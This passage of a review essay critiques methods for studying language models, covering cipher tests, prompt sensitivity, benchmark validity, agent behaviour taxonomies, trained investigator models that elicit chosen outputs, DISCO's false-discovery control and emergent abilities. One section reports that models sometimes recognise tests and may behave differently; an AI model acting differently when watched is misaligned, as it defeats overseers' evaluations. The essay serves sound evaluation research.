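Holtzman and Tan use the pair to illustrate how researchers can find hypotheses through exploration and then check them with controlled studies. McCoy and colleagues, though, worked out their main hypotheses from what developers train language models to do, not by playing with GPT-4. They also argue, convincingly, that an ordinary test would have missed the effect of improbable answers, because anyone building a cipher benchmark would encode natural sentences, which are rarely improbable.

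### Does the effect survive in reasoning models?

In September 2024, OpenAI released a preview of o1, a model trained by reinforcement learning to write out a long chain of reasoning before answering. McCoy, Yao and colleagues (2024) gave it the same cipher task in *When a language model is optimized for reasoning*. It did far better than GPT-4, the leading model of 2023, but its accuracy still ranged from 47% on the least probable sentences to 92% on the most probable. On the most probable sentences, o1 decoded shifts of 12 and 13 about equally well. On less probable sentences, it did better with 13, the more common shift.

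Even where accuracy was nearly identical, o1 used far more tokens to decode a shift of 12 than a shift of 13. The length of its reasoning can therefore show a difference in difficulty that scores close to the maximum hide.

By early 2025 the difference in accuracy between shifts had largely disappeared, at least on easy material. In *Strategy-Induct*, Chen, Huang and Chen (2026) tested OpenAI's o3-mini, a reasoning model released in January 2025, on 25 seven-letter words for each of the 25 shifts. At its highest reasoning setting, the model decoded 98.4% of the words correctly, with 10 errors in 625. Even if all 10 errors had been on one shift, o3-mini would have decoded 60% of the words for that shift, whereas GPT-4 had decoded less than 3% of sentences on each of 22 shifts.

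The two results aren't directly comparable, because a sentence offers many more chances for error than a single word. More importantly, Chen and colleagues used only letter strings that are common in text, so their experiment can't show whether improbable answers still cause errors. The large gap between common and rare shifts was specific to the models of 2023, not a permanent limit of language models. The bias towards probable answers lasted longer and was still strong in o1. Neither experiment settles whether it persists in the reasoning models of 2026. A proper test would need improbable sentences long enough to keep accuracy well below 100%.

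### Sensitivity to wording

McCoy and colleagues asked GPT-4 to multiply pairs of three-digit numbers. It got 46% right when they wrote the numbers in digits and 17% when they wrote them as words in alternating capitals, like "tWo HuNdReD". Critics conclude from such results that prompting can't be a trustworthy method.

Holtzman and Tan reply that a model's sensitivity to prompt wording is informative. A model has only the prompt to go on, so it responds to whatever the prompt implies about who is writing and what sort of text should follow. A researcher who finds that a comma changes the answer has learned something about the model. This is a good reply if the aim is to find out what affects the output, but it doesn't justify a broad claim based on a single wording.

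Researchers can account for the effect of wording by testing a sample of wordings, as they do with questions. Suppose a model's true accuracy varies across reasonable wordings with a standard deviation of 8 points. If a researcher tests only one wording, the estimate of average accuracy across wordings will still be uncertain by about 8 points, even after a million runs. With 16 independently chosen wordings, the uncertainty from wording falls to 8/√16, or 2 points. Beyond a certain number of runs, it's better to spend money on new wordings than on more runs of the same ones.

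### Choosing the prompt afterwards

Researchers who try many wordings may be tempted to report the best one. Suppose a researcher tries 20 wordings on 100 questions each, and the model's true accuracy is 50% with every wording. If the errors are independent across wordings, the highest-scoring wording will score about 59% on average. Selecting the best score would alone produce a rise nearly as large as the one from 50% to 60% in the earlier example.

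Holtzman and Tan think the charge of "prompt hacking" is mistaken. They argue that answering a question takes a model, a prompt and a way of picking tokens, so if a better prompt gets better answers, the combined system really has that ability. They think the usual problem is that people haven't searched hard enough for good prompts. They are right that nobody should treat a score from a careless prompt as the limit of what a model can do. But their argument doesn't address the arithmetic, because the 59% doesn't reflect an ability of either the model or the combined system. The researcher has to pick the wording on one set of questions and report its score on a fresh set, and she should also say how many wordings she tried.

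### Contamination and silent changes

Contamination means that test questions, or something very like them, were in the training text, so the model may be repeating an answer it has already seen. *Towards Contamination Resistant Benchmarks* (2025) uses ciphers to reduce this risk, because a researcher can encode a new sentence with any shift. The model can't have memorised the answer for a new sentence, but it may already be familiar with the task. When the researchers asked six models whether they knew the Caesar cipher, four gave an example with a shift of 3.

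McCoy and colleagues took a similar precaution with temperatures. They used only numbers above 500 that weren't multiples of 10, which excluded 99.8% of the Celsius-to-Fahrenheit pairs they found in a sample of web text. They still couldn't rule out memorisation, because OpenAI hasn't released the training data for GPT-3.5 or GPT-4.

The company behind a hosted model can also change it between experiments. McCoy and colleagues used dated versions through OpenAI's programming interface and gave the dates, so others could request the same ones. Even products with the same name may behave differently. They noticed, without testing it systematically, that GPT-4 in the chat window was much better at reversing a list of words than the version they were studying. Dated versions help only as long as the company keeps them available. A researcher who needs to repeat an experiment exactly in five years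 is better off using a model with open weights. One who has to use a hosted model can alternate the two prompts during the experiment, so that any change affects both.

### Tests that don't measure what they name

A carefully run study can still measure the wrong thing. Chen and colleagues also gave o3-mini a prompt that told it to identify a strategy before solving the problem, and its score on the cipher words dropped from 98.4% to 24.6%. They attribute the drop to answer formats that their scoring didn't accept. Someone who saw only the lower score would conclude that o3-mini is bad at ciphers. The same prompt gave 72.2% at the lowest reasoning setting, so a reader might even conclude that thinking for longer makes the model worse.

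In psychology, construct validity is the degree to which a test score is evidence about what the test claims to measure. *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) reports a review by 29 experts of 445 language-model benchmarks from leading conferences. Only 53.4% of the papers gave any evidence of construct validity, and only 16.0% used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results. Some of the ratings required judgement, and agreement between two reviewers of the same paper was only moderate, but the reviewers would have to have misread many papers for the true percentages to be high.

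Bean and colleagues recommend testing the incidental skills separately. If a test demands a particular format, the researcher should check whether the model can produce that format on trivial questions, and let it try again when only the format was wrong. They also warn that the source of the questions can limit what a score shows. For example, exams that don't allow calculators use numbers that are easy to work with, so a good score doesn't predict how a model will handle awkward numbers.

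A single flawed test might matter less if many tests of the same ability give similar results. Kearns (2025), in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, takes this approach, looking for a few underlying abilities that account for scores on many benchmarks. Larger models tend to do better on nearly everything, so when researchers apply the standard methods from psychology, the main "ability" they find is often little more than the model's size. Kearns gets more interpretable results by explicitly including size in the analysis. However, averaging only removes errors that differ from test to test, so it would not correct the scores if every mathematics benchmark had leaked into the training data.

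### When the model recognises the test

Holtzman and Tan claim that language models have no observer effects. This is true in the narrow sense that the same input gives the same probabilities, whoever sends it. A model also carries nothing over from one run to the next unless somebody puts it in the prompt.

But test prompts share features that a model can detect in its input, such as tidy questions, invented companies and convenient temptations. In September 2025 Apollo Research, an organisation that tests AI systems for deceptive behaviour, and OpenAI reported that recent models sometimes recognise that they are being tested. If a model then responds differently, a study can be repeatable and still give the wrong idea of how the model behaves in ordinary use. Repeating the study would make its result more precise without correcting this error.

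Whether a model recognises that it is being tested matters more for some behaviours than for others. It's hard to see how this would help a model decode a cipher that shifts each letter by 12. But it could easily affect whether a model lies or breaks a rule, because training may have rewarded good conduct in situations that look like tests. Researchers can study the problem by keeping the task fixed, varying how much the prompt looks like a test, and seeing whether the behaviour changes. If it does, the behaviour depends on the appearance of a test; if not, they have some reassurance, but only about the cues they varied.

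## How do researchers find behaviours that nobody has listed?

A controlled study needs a hypothesis, which can come from theory, as with the ciphers, or from a chance observation, as with GPT-2 and "TL;DR". Bottom-up probing is meant to rely less on chance. Researchers collect many controlled interactions with a model and build a catalogue of behaviours from them, without starting from a list of expected abilities. This method doesn't involve neurons, although Holtzman and colleagues use "bottom-up" to mean explaining a model from its neurons upwards.

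Much of the recent work is on agents, which are programs that run a language model in a loop. The model's output names an action, such as running code, and the program carries it out and adds the result to the model's input for the next step. A run can last hours and leaves a long written record, called a trajectory, that researchers can search for behaviours.

### Agents with nothing to do

One way to look for unlisted behaviour is to give an agent no task and see what it does. Szeider (2025), in *What Do LLM Agents Do When Left Alone?*, tried this with six models, running each one three times for ten cycles. In every cycle the agent received a prompt saying that it had no external task and could do what it wanted. It could save notes in a memory and send messages to a human operator, who could only reply. Its final text in one cycle became part of its input for the next.

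Szeider sorted the runs into three patterns:

| Model | Carried out a project | Ran experiments on its own behaviour | Wrote philosophy about its own nature |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 3 | 0 | 0 |
| o3 | 3 | 0 | 0 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 0 | 0 | 3 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0 | 2 | 1 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| Grok 4 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

In one o3 run, the agent started with facts about ant colonies and then designed a routing algorithm in which simulated ants mark bad paths with a "negative pheromone". It wrote a test program it had no way to run, then found four bugs by working through the code. A Gemini agent predicted that it would begin its next cycle by messaging the operator. It instead began by reading its stored notes about itself, so it redesigned the experiment to predict broader kinds of action.

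Three runs can't support Szeider's description of some models as adopting one pattern "deterministically". A model that wrote philosophy in only half its runs would still have a one in eight chance of doing so in all three. He also used settings at which the models nearly always pick the most likely token, which tends to make repeated runs alike.

The evidence that models differ is better. All six runs of OpenAI's two models produced projects, and only one run of any other model did. If the choice of model made no difference, the chance of this would be about 1 in 2,650. Szeider could have picked any of 15 pairs of models and any of three patterns after seeing the results, but even allowing for all 45 combinations, the chance is less than 2%.

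The patterns are harder to interpret because the agents, though given no task, still received some direction. The prompt described the agent as designed for "continuous exploration", and the operator's replies influenced some runs. For example, the operator told the Gemini agent that the aim was to see "what emerges" when an agent is free to investigate, and the agent then chose emergence as its first topic. Szeider also reports no independent check of how he sorted the runs. He counted a Grok agent that built a simulation of emotions as carrying out a project, but he noted its philosophical undertones, and someone else might have classified it differently.

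### Building a taxonomy

The label "wrote philosophy" describes a whole run. To compare thousands of runs, researchers need names for smaller pieces of behaviour and rules for applying those names. In *How to Interpret Agent Behavior*, Gao, Sun and colleagues (2026) offer a taxonomy called Act-ONOMY, with 10 actions, 46 subactions and 120 narrower "leaf" categories. For instance, if an agent writes that its changes to a program have worked, the action is reasoning, the subaction is inferring and the leaf is "conclude success from evidence".

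The categories come from what researchers have written about agents rather than directly from trajectories. Gao and colleagues collected 780 sentences about agent behaviour from 35 papers and set aside 116, from seven papers, for testing. Dropping the off-topic papers left 565 sentences from 20 papers. They took their first categories from an existing theory of language agents. A language model then suggested a category for each sentence, and six of the researchers accepted the suggestion, renamed the category, proposed a new one or discarded the sentence. After several rounds of discussion, they had 158 sentences supporting 120 leaf categories, so many of these categories are supported by only one sentence.

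To check the categories, two of the researchers separately labelled 20 sentences that neither had seen. They measured their agreement with Cohen's kappa:

κ = (p_o − p_e) / (1 − p_e)

Here p_o is the share of sentences on which they agreed, and p_e is the share on which they would have agreed by chance. A kappa of 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is no better than chance. Their kappa was 0.87 for actions and 0.72 for subactions. Kappa between a language model and one of the researchers was 0.74 for actions and 0.71 for subactions. These figures are rough because there were only 20 sentences. If chance agreement is 15%, for example, one extra disagreement lowers kappa by about 0.06.

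Gao and colleagues then had the language model label all the sentences they had set aside. They found no new actions, and the new subactions were small variations on existing ones, so they judge the list of actions to be close to complete. But this only tests whether the list covers what researchers write in papers. An agent could do something often without anyone having described it. Theory also supplied some of the categories. Some subactions have no supporting sentences, and the taxonomy separates "learning" from "reflecting" although the papers often use them interchangeably.

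The labels can still reveal behaviour that a success rate doesn't capture. In one failed run, SWE-agent, a program that tries to fix software bugs, wrote that it ought to test its fix, noted that it couldn't run the server it needed, and submitted the fix anyway. Gao and colleagues looked for this pattern in 32 runs and found it in 4 of 16 failures and 1 of 16 successes. If the pattern were unrelated to failure, a split at least this uneven in the same direction would still occur about one time in six. The pattern recurs, but its link with failure is unconfirmed.

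Other researchers derive categories from the trajectories themselves. *ATLAS* (Lopez-Miguel, Bartocci and colleagues, 2026) uses a language model to propose categories for the raw steps, merge those that mean the same and label every step with the remaining categories. This avoids relying on published descriptions, but the categories depend on what the labelling model picks out.

In *Agents Are Systems, Not Models*, Wiedmann, Girrbach and colleagues (2026) released 18,240 trajectories of agents working on scientific tasks and derived a taxonomy from them. They used it to show that telling an agent to verify its answer had little effect on how it verified, but giving it a dedicated verification tool had a large effect. About 54% of the variance in scores came from repeated runs of identical configurations, so a single run is a poor guide to what an agent usually does.

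### Training one model to investigate another

Some behaviours appear only after an unusual prompt, and waiting for one could take a very long time. In *Eliciting Language Model Behaviors with Investigator Agents*, Li, Chowdhury and colleagues (2025) trained an investigator language model to write prompts that produce a chosen response from a target model. If the chosen response is "over the lazy dog", good prompts include "Repeat after me: over the lazy dog" and "The quick brown fox jumps".

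Let *x* be a prompt, *y* the chosen response, p_m the target's probabilities and p_θ the investigator's. Training tries to maximise

E[log p_m(y | x)] + β₁·H(p_θ) − β₂·H(p_θ, p_m)

The first term is high when the prompts make the chosen response likely. The second is the entropy of the investigator's prompts, which is high when the investigator writes many different prompts for the same response. The third is the average of −log p_m(x), which is high when the prompts are improbable text, so subtracting it discourages gibberish. The constants β₁ and β₂ set the weight given to variety and fluency.

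Working out which prompt would lead a model to a given response is harder than seeing how it responds to a given prompt. Li and colleagues therefore began by giving the target a million passages of web text and recording how it continued each one. They then trained the investigator to predict the passage from the continuation. Next, they had the investigator write several prompts for each response and trained it to prefer those that made the response more likely. This improved its prompts but also made them repetitive, with many versions of "repeat after me". They then trained further versions with a penalty for any prompt that earlier versions were likely to write. Some of these versions found new strategies, such as starting with a list of topics that leads naturally to the response.

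They tested the investigator on 4,096 continuations for which they already knew a prompt that worked. Combining all the versions more than tripled the entropy of the prompts compared with the repetitive version. The average score of the best prompt also rose, from −0.62 to −0.53. A score of 0 would mean the target was certain to give the chosen response.

In this test, the target model's probabilities determine whether a prompt works. When the chosen behaviour is a description instead of an exact string, a separate judge has to assess the response. Li and colleagues took wrong answers from TruthfulQA, a benchmark about common misconceptions, and tried to get a small Meta model, Llama 3.1 8B, to support them. One wrong answer was that matadors wave red capes because the colour red angers bulls. A judging model estimated the probability that each response supported the misconception. With 25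 prompts for each of 3,600 wrong answers, the full method succeeded on 85%. The first stage of training alone reached 82%, so the later stages added little here.

The 85% figure is less impressive than it sounds, because if each prompt had an independent 7% chance of working, at least one of 25 prompts would work 84% of the time. The judge was also the same model as the target, so it may have shared the target's mistakes. Some of the successes are doubtful too. To get support for the claim that a vampire's bite turns people into vampires, the investigator wrote a first-person horror story. The target continued the story by describing an enzyme in the vampire's saliva, which most readers would call fiction rather than a false belief.

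Li and colleagues' method also needs someone to name the behaviour first. It can find unexpected ways of producing that behaviour, but not behaviours that nobody has thought of. To find those, researchers can ask a model to propose and test its own hypotheses about the target model.

### When most guesses are wrong

Suppose a model generates 200 hypotheses, of which 20 are true, and researchers test each one. The test passes 5% of false hypotheses (its false-positive rate) and 80% of true ones (its power). On average, 16 of the 20 true hypotheses pass, along with 9 of the 180 false ones, so 36% of the 25 reported discoveries are false.

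Each test is sound, but false hypotheses outnumber true ones by nine to one, so even if only a small share of them pass, they make up a sizeable part of the discoveries. About 6% of the discoveries would be false if 100 of the 200 hypotheses were true, and about 86% if only 2 were. The researcher doesn't know how many of the hypotheses are true, and so doesn't know what share of the discoveries is false.

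A strict remedy is to divide the error rate by the number of tests and accept only results with a p-value below 0.05/200, or 0.00025. (A p-value is the probability of a result at least this strong if the hypothesis is false.) This makes even one false discovery unlikely, but it also throws away many true ones. Madras, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Reliable Behavior Discovery via False Discovery Rate Control*, choose a milder standard and limit the expected share of discoveries that are false:

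FDR = E[ |N ∩ R| / max(|R|, 1) ]

Here R is the set of hypotheses that the search reports and N is the set of false hypotheses, so the fraction is the share of reported hypotheses that are false. The maximum in the denominator avoids dividing by zero when the search reports nothing. The main experiments use a limit, α, of 10%.

### How DISCO works

Madras and colleagues, who work at Google DeepMind, call their method DISCO. A search has a fixed budget of prompts, which it spends in rounds:

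1. A language model picks a hypothesis, which can be a new one or one that needs more data. For example, it might claim that the target's summaries of famous novels exceed 100 words more than 20% of the time.
2. Before a hypothesis's first test, the model commits to a statistical test and to the rate that the behaviour has to beat.
3. A separate call to the model writes the prompts, with no access to earlier results.
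4. The target answers, and the chosen test turns the scored answers into a p-value.
5. DISCO converts the p-value into an "e-value" and multiplies it into a running total for that hypothesis.

An e-value is a non-negative number that averages at most 1 if the hypothesis is false. It works like a bet. Someone who stakes a dollar on a false hypothesis at fair odds can't expect to make money, so a large gain is evidence that the hypothesis is true. DISCO uses the conversion

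e = κ·p^(κ−1)

with κ between 0 and 1. For κ = 0.5, a p-value of 0.01 gives an e-value of 5, and a p-value of 0.5 gives 0.71. Two rounds with p-values of 0.01 give 5 × 5 = 25. The product also averages at most 1 when the hypothesis is false, so the search can return to a promising hypothesis without making the evidence look stronger than it is. If researchers instead kept collecting data until an ordinary p-value fell below 0.05, they would accept far too many false hypotheses.

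In the experiments, DISCO stopped testing a hypothesis once its total reached 50 or fell below 0.99, or after three rounds. When testing ends, the basic procedure ranks all K hypotheses by their totals and reports the top k, where k is the largest number for which the k-th total is at least K/(αk). With 30 hypotheses and α = 0.1, a single discovery would need a total of at least 300, while five discoveries would each need at least 60.

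Earlier versions of this procedure require researchers to fix K, the number of hypotheses, in advance. A limit of 900 prompts in batches of 30 allows up to 30 hypotheses, so they have to set K at 30. If the search then uses two batches for each hypothesis, it tests only 15, but five discoveries still need a total of 60 each. DISCO sets K at the 15 hypotheses tested, which lowers the required total to 30.

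This creates a new risk, because the results might influence how many hypotheses the search tests. DISCO therefore gives the model that picks hypotheses only a coarse label for each earlier result, such as "moderate evidence", and never the target's answers. Madras and colleagues prove that this controls the false discovery rate, given some assumptions about the tests and the target. They also tried a variant that reveals the exact totals and the answers, which can make the guarantee much looser. Where they ran both versions, they report the average of the two results.

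### What DISCO found

Madras and colleagues tried the method on five harmless tasks. Two were about text: when recipes are longer in French than in English, and when answers contain no hedging words. Three were about images: which coat colours cats get when the prompt doesn't mention colour, when people appear right-handed, and when a model can complete a mirror image.

The researchers compared DISCO with five methods that use no statistical tests. The simplest asks the target model to describe its own behaviour. Two others spread prompts over a fixed list of categories, one of them with repeated samples. A fourth invents edge cases in response to earlier answers, and the fifth is an investigator that keeps a log of everything it has tried. Since nobody has a list of a real model's true behaviours, a fresh copy of the discovery model tested each finding on 100 new prompts.

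| Method | Confirmed findings per search, text | Estimated FDR, text | Confirmed findings per search, images | Estimated FDR, images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asking the target | 1.0 | 93% | 3.6 | 67% |
| Investigator with a log | 4.0 | 27% | 3.5 | 53% |
| The same investigator, with half the budget spent on testing | 3.0 | 2% | 2.4 | 10% |
| Fixed evidence threshold | 7.9 | 1% | 5.9 | 1% |
| DISCO | 7.1 | 0% | 6.9 | 1% |

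The estimated rate allows for the fact that a real but small effect can fail to replicate in 100 prompts, so it isn't simply the share of findings that failed. One of DISCO's confirmed findings was that a Google image model draws more orange cats when the prompt describes a gentle cat than when it describes an aggressive one. By contrast, asking OpenAI's GPT-image-2 about itself led to the claim that it did badly at mirroring complex patterns, but it succeeded on 99 of 100 new attempts.

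The untested methods are clearly unreliable on average, though their rates varied from 8% to 100% depending on the task and the models. DISCO's advantage over a simple rule is less clear. The fixed-threshold method reports a hypothesis as soon as its total passes 10, with no guarantee about the false discovery rate, yet it was about as accurate as DISCO and confirmed more findings on text. In a simulation where true behaviours were very sparse, the same rule exceeded the intended false discovery rate. This fits the arithmetic of the 200 hypotheses, because the guarantee matters most when good guesses are rare. The simple rule may have done well on the real tasks because the discovery models were good at guessing about recipes and cats.

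A confirmed finding can also be uninteresting. In the recipe task, a hypothesis passed if the English version was shorter in significantly more than 10% of pairs. Many dishes meet that threshold even if their recipes are usually of similar length in the two languages.

### What a catalogue leaves out

A low false discovery rate means that most entries in a catalogue are right, but the catalogue may still lack many behaviours. Nobody knows how many behaviours a real model has, so Madras and colleagues could measure coverage only in their simulation, where they had planted the behaviours themselves. Every method found a small share of them.

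If a behaviour occurs on 1 prompt in 10,000, a random sample of 10,000 prompts has a 37% chance of missing it. Reducing that chance to 5% takes about 30,000 prompts. Researchers can also use the number of kinds of behaviour they have seen exactly once to estimate the chance that the next observation will be of a new kind. By a rule I. J. Good developed from an idea of Alan Turing's, if 30 kinds appear only once in 1,000 observations, that chance is about 30/1,000, or 3%.

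Both calculations assume that the sample comes from the prompts the researcher cares about, but every method restricts its prompts. Szeider's agents could only write, save notes and send messages, so the study could not show what they would do with a web browser. Li and colleagues' objective penalises gibberish, which keeps the prompts readable but makes it harder to find behaviour that only gibberish sets off. Each DISCO search started from an instruction that named the topic, and Madras and colleagues warn that a finding may not hold for prompts generated differently.

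The results also depend on which model does the judging. Szeider asked all six models to rate every agent's history on a ten-point scale, from no experience to the full experience of a human. The correlation between raters was only 0.23. For the same histories, GPT-5's ratings averaged 1.6 and Sonnet 4's averaged 6.9, so a catalogue built on one model's ratings would look very different from a catalogue built on the other's.

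When judges disagree, researchers can tell that something is wrong, but judges that all share a blind spot will agree. In the DISCO experiments, the same model proposed the findings and checked them, so it could easily misread an answer during the search and again during the check. This matters less when a program can do the measuring, as one did for recipe length and the accuracy of mirror images, but then someone must already know what to measure. A judge that reads answers one at a time will also miss patterns that exist only across thousands of them, such as a slight preference for certain names in stories.

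## What does the framing predict about abilities that appear with scale?

A catalogue of behaviours describes an existing model, but people also want to know what a larger one will be able to do. Most of the argument about this goes back to *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* by Wei, Tay and colleagues (2022). They introduced the idea of emergent abilities, which larger models have and smaller models lack, and concluded that nobody could have predicted them just by extrapolation. According to McKenzie, the paper had received more than 5,500 citations within four years.

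### The original evidence

Wei and colleagues mostly collected scores that others had already published. Many came from few-shot prompting, in which the prompt gives a few worked examples before a new question. The model families were OpenAI's GPT-3, Google's LaMDA and PaLM, and DeepMind's Gopher and Chinchilla. On each task, the smaller models scored about as well as random guessing, but scores rose steeply beyond a certain size. On MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering 57 subjects, models with about 10 billion parameters or fewer did no better than guessing, while models with 70 to 280 billion did much better.

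They also included techniques that help only large models. For example, asking LaMDA for step-by-step working improved its answers to mathematical word problems only in its larger versions. The table gives the sizes at which they report that some of these abilities and techniques first appeared. Training computation is the number of arithmetic operations used in training.

| Ability or technique | Model | Parameters | Training computation |
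|---|---|---|---|
| Writing out working for 8-digit addition, after extra training | LaMDA | 40 million | 8.9 × 10¹⁹ |
| Adding and subtracting 3-digit numbers | GPT-3 | 13 billion | 2.3 × 10²² |
| Step-by-step working on word problems | LaMDA | 68 billion | 1.3 × 10²³ |
| Adding and subtracting 4- and 5-digit numbers | GPT-3 | 175 billion | 3.1 × 10²³ |
| Avoiding common misconceptions (TruthfulQA) | Gopher | 280 billion | 5.0 × 10²³ |
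| Telling whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences | PaLM | 540 billion | 2.5 × 10²⁴ |

Wei and colleagues call these changes phase transitions, and McKenzie credits them with making that comparison rigorous, which seems too generous. Water has one freezing point at a given pressure, but the sizes in the table differ by a factor of more than 13,000, and Wei and colleagues accept that better data or training could lower any of them. They describe a shape that many curves share but give no theory of where the steep part should fall.

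A large model's failure at a task is weak evidence that its design can't do the task, as the last row of the table illustrates. GPT-3 failed the test of word meanings even at 175 billion parameters, and its developers suggested that its design or training objective might be the cause. PaLM had the same basic design and also failed at 62 billion parameters, but it succeeded at 540 billion.

### Three-digit addition

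The best-known example comes from the paper that introduced GPT-3, *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (2020). OpenAI's researchers asked models of different sizes 2,000 questions such as "What is 556 plus 497?" and counted only exact answers as correct. The largest model (175 billion parameters) got 80.2% right. Ganguli, Hernandez and colleagues (2022) report in *Predictability and Surprise in Large Generative Models* that the 13-billion-parameter model got 8% right and every model below 6 billion parameters got less than 1%.

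With 2,000 questions, the standard error of the top score is only about 0.9 points, so the rise is not noise. Memorisation doesn't explain it either. The researchers searched the training data for the addition problems in their test and found only 17 of the 2,000. The model also made mistakes such as failing to carry a 1, which suggests it was attempting the calculation.

It is much less clear that the ability arrived suddenly. OpenAI tested no model between 13 and 175 billion parameters, a gap of more than thirteenfold, and nearly all of the rise happened inside that gap. A smooth curve fits the published figures. If *p* is the share of right answers and N is the number of parameters in billions, one such curve is

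p/(1 − p) = 0.002 · N^1.47

The left-hand side is the odds of a right answer, and doubling the model's size multiplies the odds by about 2.8. The curve's two constants were chosen so that it gives 8% at 13 billion parameters and 80% at 175 billion. It also gives 0.9% at 2.7 billion and 0.3% at 1.3 billion, in line with the reported "less than 1%". The curve therefore fits the reported figures without a threshold, but this doesn't prove that it is right, since there are no scores between 13 billion and 175 billion to check it against.

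Much smaller models can also add now than in 2020. Baeumel, Gurgurov and colleagues (2025), in *Modular Arithmetic*, gave newer models three-digit additions with one worked example. Meta's Llama 3, with 8 billion parameters, got all 1,000 right, and OLMo 2, with 7 billion, got 99%. Their test was easier because none of the sums involved carrying, which is true of only about one in six random three-digit sums. But this can't account for the whole difference, because even if all the 13-billion-parameter GPT-3 model's right answers had been to sums without carrying, it would have solved only about half of those sums.

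### Predictable loss and surprising abilities

Ganguli and colleagues at Anthropic used the addition scores to illustrate that a developer can estimate a larger model's pretraining loss before paying to train it, but may have little idea which tasks the model will be able to do. They argue that the predictable loss speeds up development by making the investment safer, while the unpredictable abilities make the consequences hard to anticipate. They compare this to the weather, where the average for a season is easier to forecast than a particular day.

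The other examples vary in strength. On MMLU, where guessing gives 25%, DeepMind's Gopher models scored under 30% at every size below 6 billion parameters and 60% at 280 billion. The share of programs from a Google model that solved a given problem rose only from 6% to 13% when the model doubled in size. This was faster than the earlier improvement, but the larger model still failed most of the time.

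Ganguli and colleagues also describe a kind of surprise that doesn't come from scale. The game AI Dungeon used a version of GPT-3 fine-tuned for fantasy role-playing, and players found that the right inputs could get it to discuss any topic. The model already had these abilities when the game's makers released it. Someone who discovers an ability in a large model therefore needs to check whether smaller models lack it or nobody has tried the right prompt on them.

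### Three separate predictions

Viewing language models as complex systems gives good reason to expect that large models will show behaviours nobody designed. People who take this view often also expect new abilities to arrive abruptly as models grow, and expect that nobody will be able to foresee their arrival, but the framing doesn't entail either.

Holtzman and colleagues have evidence that language models can lack abilities they were designed to have and develop others they were not designed for. Engineers built several models to use information from far back in a long text, but later tests suggested that these models often failed to do so. BERT, an early Google model trained to fill in missing words, stored many facts that people could retrieve, although nobody had trained it for that task. We should expect such mismatches if a model's behaviour is hard to work out from its parts.

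Wei and colleagues trace their general idea of emergence, in which quantitative changes produce qualitative ones, to Anderson's essay. But Anderson's example of a series of molecules doesn't require a sudden change at a particular weight. Flipping becomes slower as the molecules get heavier, until a chemist can ignore it. In *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models*, Berti, Giorgi and Kasneci (2025) conclude that an abrupt curve is neither necessary nor sufficient for emergence in Anderson's sense. A household fuse shows why it isn't sufficient, because the fuse fails abruptly at a certain current and the melting point of its wire explains the failure.

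GPT-3 has some abilities that nobody designed and that grew fairly smoothly with model size. OpenAI tested it on words with scrambled letters or extra symbols inserted, and accuracy generally rose steadily with size. Yet Wei and colleagues, using results from a different test, list unscrambling words among the abilities that appear suddenly. OpenAI put 100 worked examples in each prompt, while the other test used two. The tests also differed in other ways, so the number of examples may not fully explain the different results, but the shape of the curve clearly isn't a fixed property of the ability.

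The framing implies that a large model's behaviour is hard to predict from its parts, but predicting it from the behaviour of smaller models can be much easier. The claim that nobody can foresee an ability confuses these two kinds of prediction. Pretraining loss is the clearest example of the difference, since developers can forecast it without being able to derive it from the rule for a single neuron. Particular abilities may be harder to forecast than loss. Researchers have developed methods for forecasting them, but experiments have to test whether those methods work.

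Abruptness and unpredictability don't imply each other. The giant cluster in a random network appears abruptly, at a point we can calculate in advance. A smooth improvement can surprise people who have measured too few models to see the trend.

The dispute over sudden jumps in ability can't settle whether language models are complex systems. Some researchers argue that many of the jumps come from the way people score answers. Even if scoring explains every jump, a model's behaviour will still be hard to derive from its weights. Any jumps it doesn't explain will be an interesting fact about language models, but not one that the framing predicted.

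### Is it all in-context learning?

On a rival account, emergent abilities are mostly a single ability, in-context learning. Larger models are better at it, so they do better on any test that explains the task or gives examples in the prompt. Berti and colleagues note that people often use "emergent abilities" to mean little more than in-context learning. Instruction tuning, which is further training on many tasks phrased as instructions, may add to the effect because it teaches a model to do what a prompt asks even without examples.

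To test this account, researchers can take a model without instruction tuning and vary the number of examples in the prompt. OpenAI did this with the largest GPT-3 model:

| Task | No examples | One example | Full set of examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Remove symbols inserted in a word | 8% | 45% | 67% |
| Restore a word whose letters have been rotated | 4% | 22% | 38% |
| Add 4-digit numbers | 4% | 14% | 26% |
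| Multiply 2-digit numbers | 20% | 27% | 29% |

The account fits the word puzzles well. GPT-3 could rarely solve them without examples, and OpenAI's researchers also thought it was learning these tasks from the prompt. The account fits multiplication badly, because the model kept about two-thirds of its score without examples. Across the arithmetic tests, the largest model did considerably better without examples than any smaller model did with them, so examples in the prompt can't fully explain the difference between the largest model and the smaller ones.

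A defender could point out that even a bare question shows the model what kind of text should follow, so removing the examples doesn't remove every cue. But if responding to that cue counts as in-context learning, the term covers nearly anything a model does with a prompt. The account also doesn't explain why larger models learn more from the same examples. Elhage and colleagues found a basic form of in-context learning in models with two layers, so the difference isn't simply that small models lack it.

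The evidence on instruction tuning is also mixed. Wei and colleagues report that one version of it worsened the performance of models with 8 billion parameters or fewer and helped only at 68 billion. Other researchers soon got similar behaviour from an 11-billion-parameter model with a different design. OpenAI then used human feedback to train a 1.3-billion-parameter model whose answers people preferred to those of much larger models. So instruction tuning can give a small model skills that once seemed to need a large one. But it isn't necessary for addition, because Baeumel and colleagues tested models that had only been pretrained. They included one worked example, so in-context learning may still have contributed to their result.

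### Why jumps between released models don't test the claim

Wei and colleagues define emergent abilities in terms of scale, but people often use the term for anything a new model can do that the previous one couldn't. A larger new model has usually also been trained on different data and with different methods, so its size may not explain the new ability. On 14 tasks from BIG-Bench, a large collection of tests, the 62-billion-parameter PaLM scored above chance, while LaMDA with 137 billion parameters and GPT-3 with 175 billion did not. Wei and colleagues suggest that PaLM's better data and some details of its design may be responsible. If that PaLM model had been the largest of the three, the same scores would have looked like an effect of size.

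The program around a model can matter as much as the model itself. Steele and Katz (2026), in *Scaling Trends for Multi-Hop Contextual Reasoning in Mid-Scale Language Models*, gave models invented documents and asked them to guess a password. Solving a puzzle might require finding a relative's name in one place and the relative's year of birth in another. Llama 3 with 8 billion parameters solved 5 of 15 puzzles alone. When the researchers had it play three roles in turn (collecting facts, forming hypotheses and making guesses), it solved 12 of 15 with no change to its size or training.

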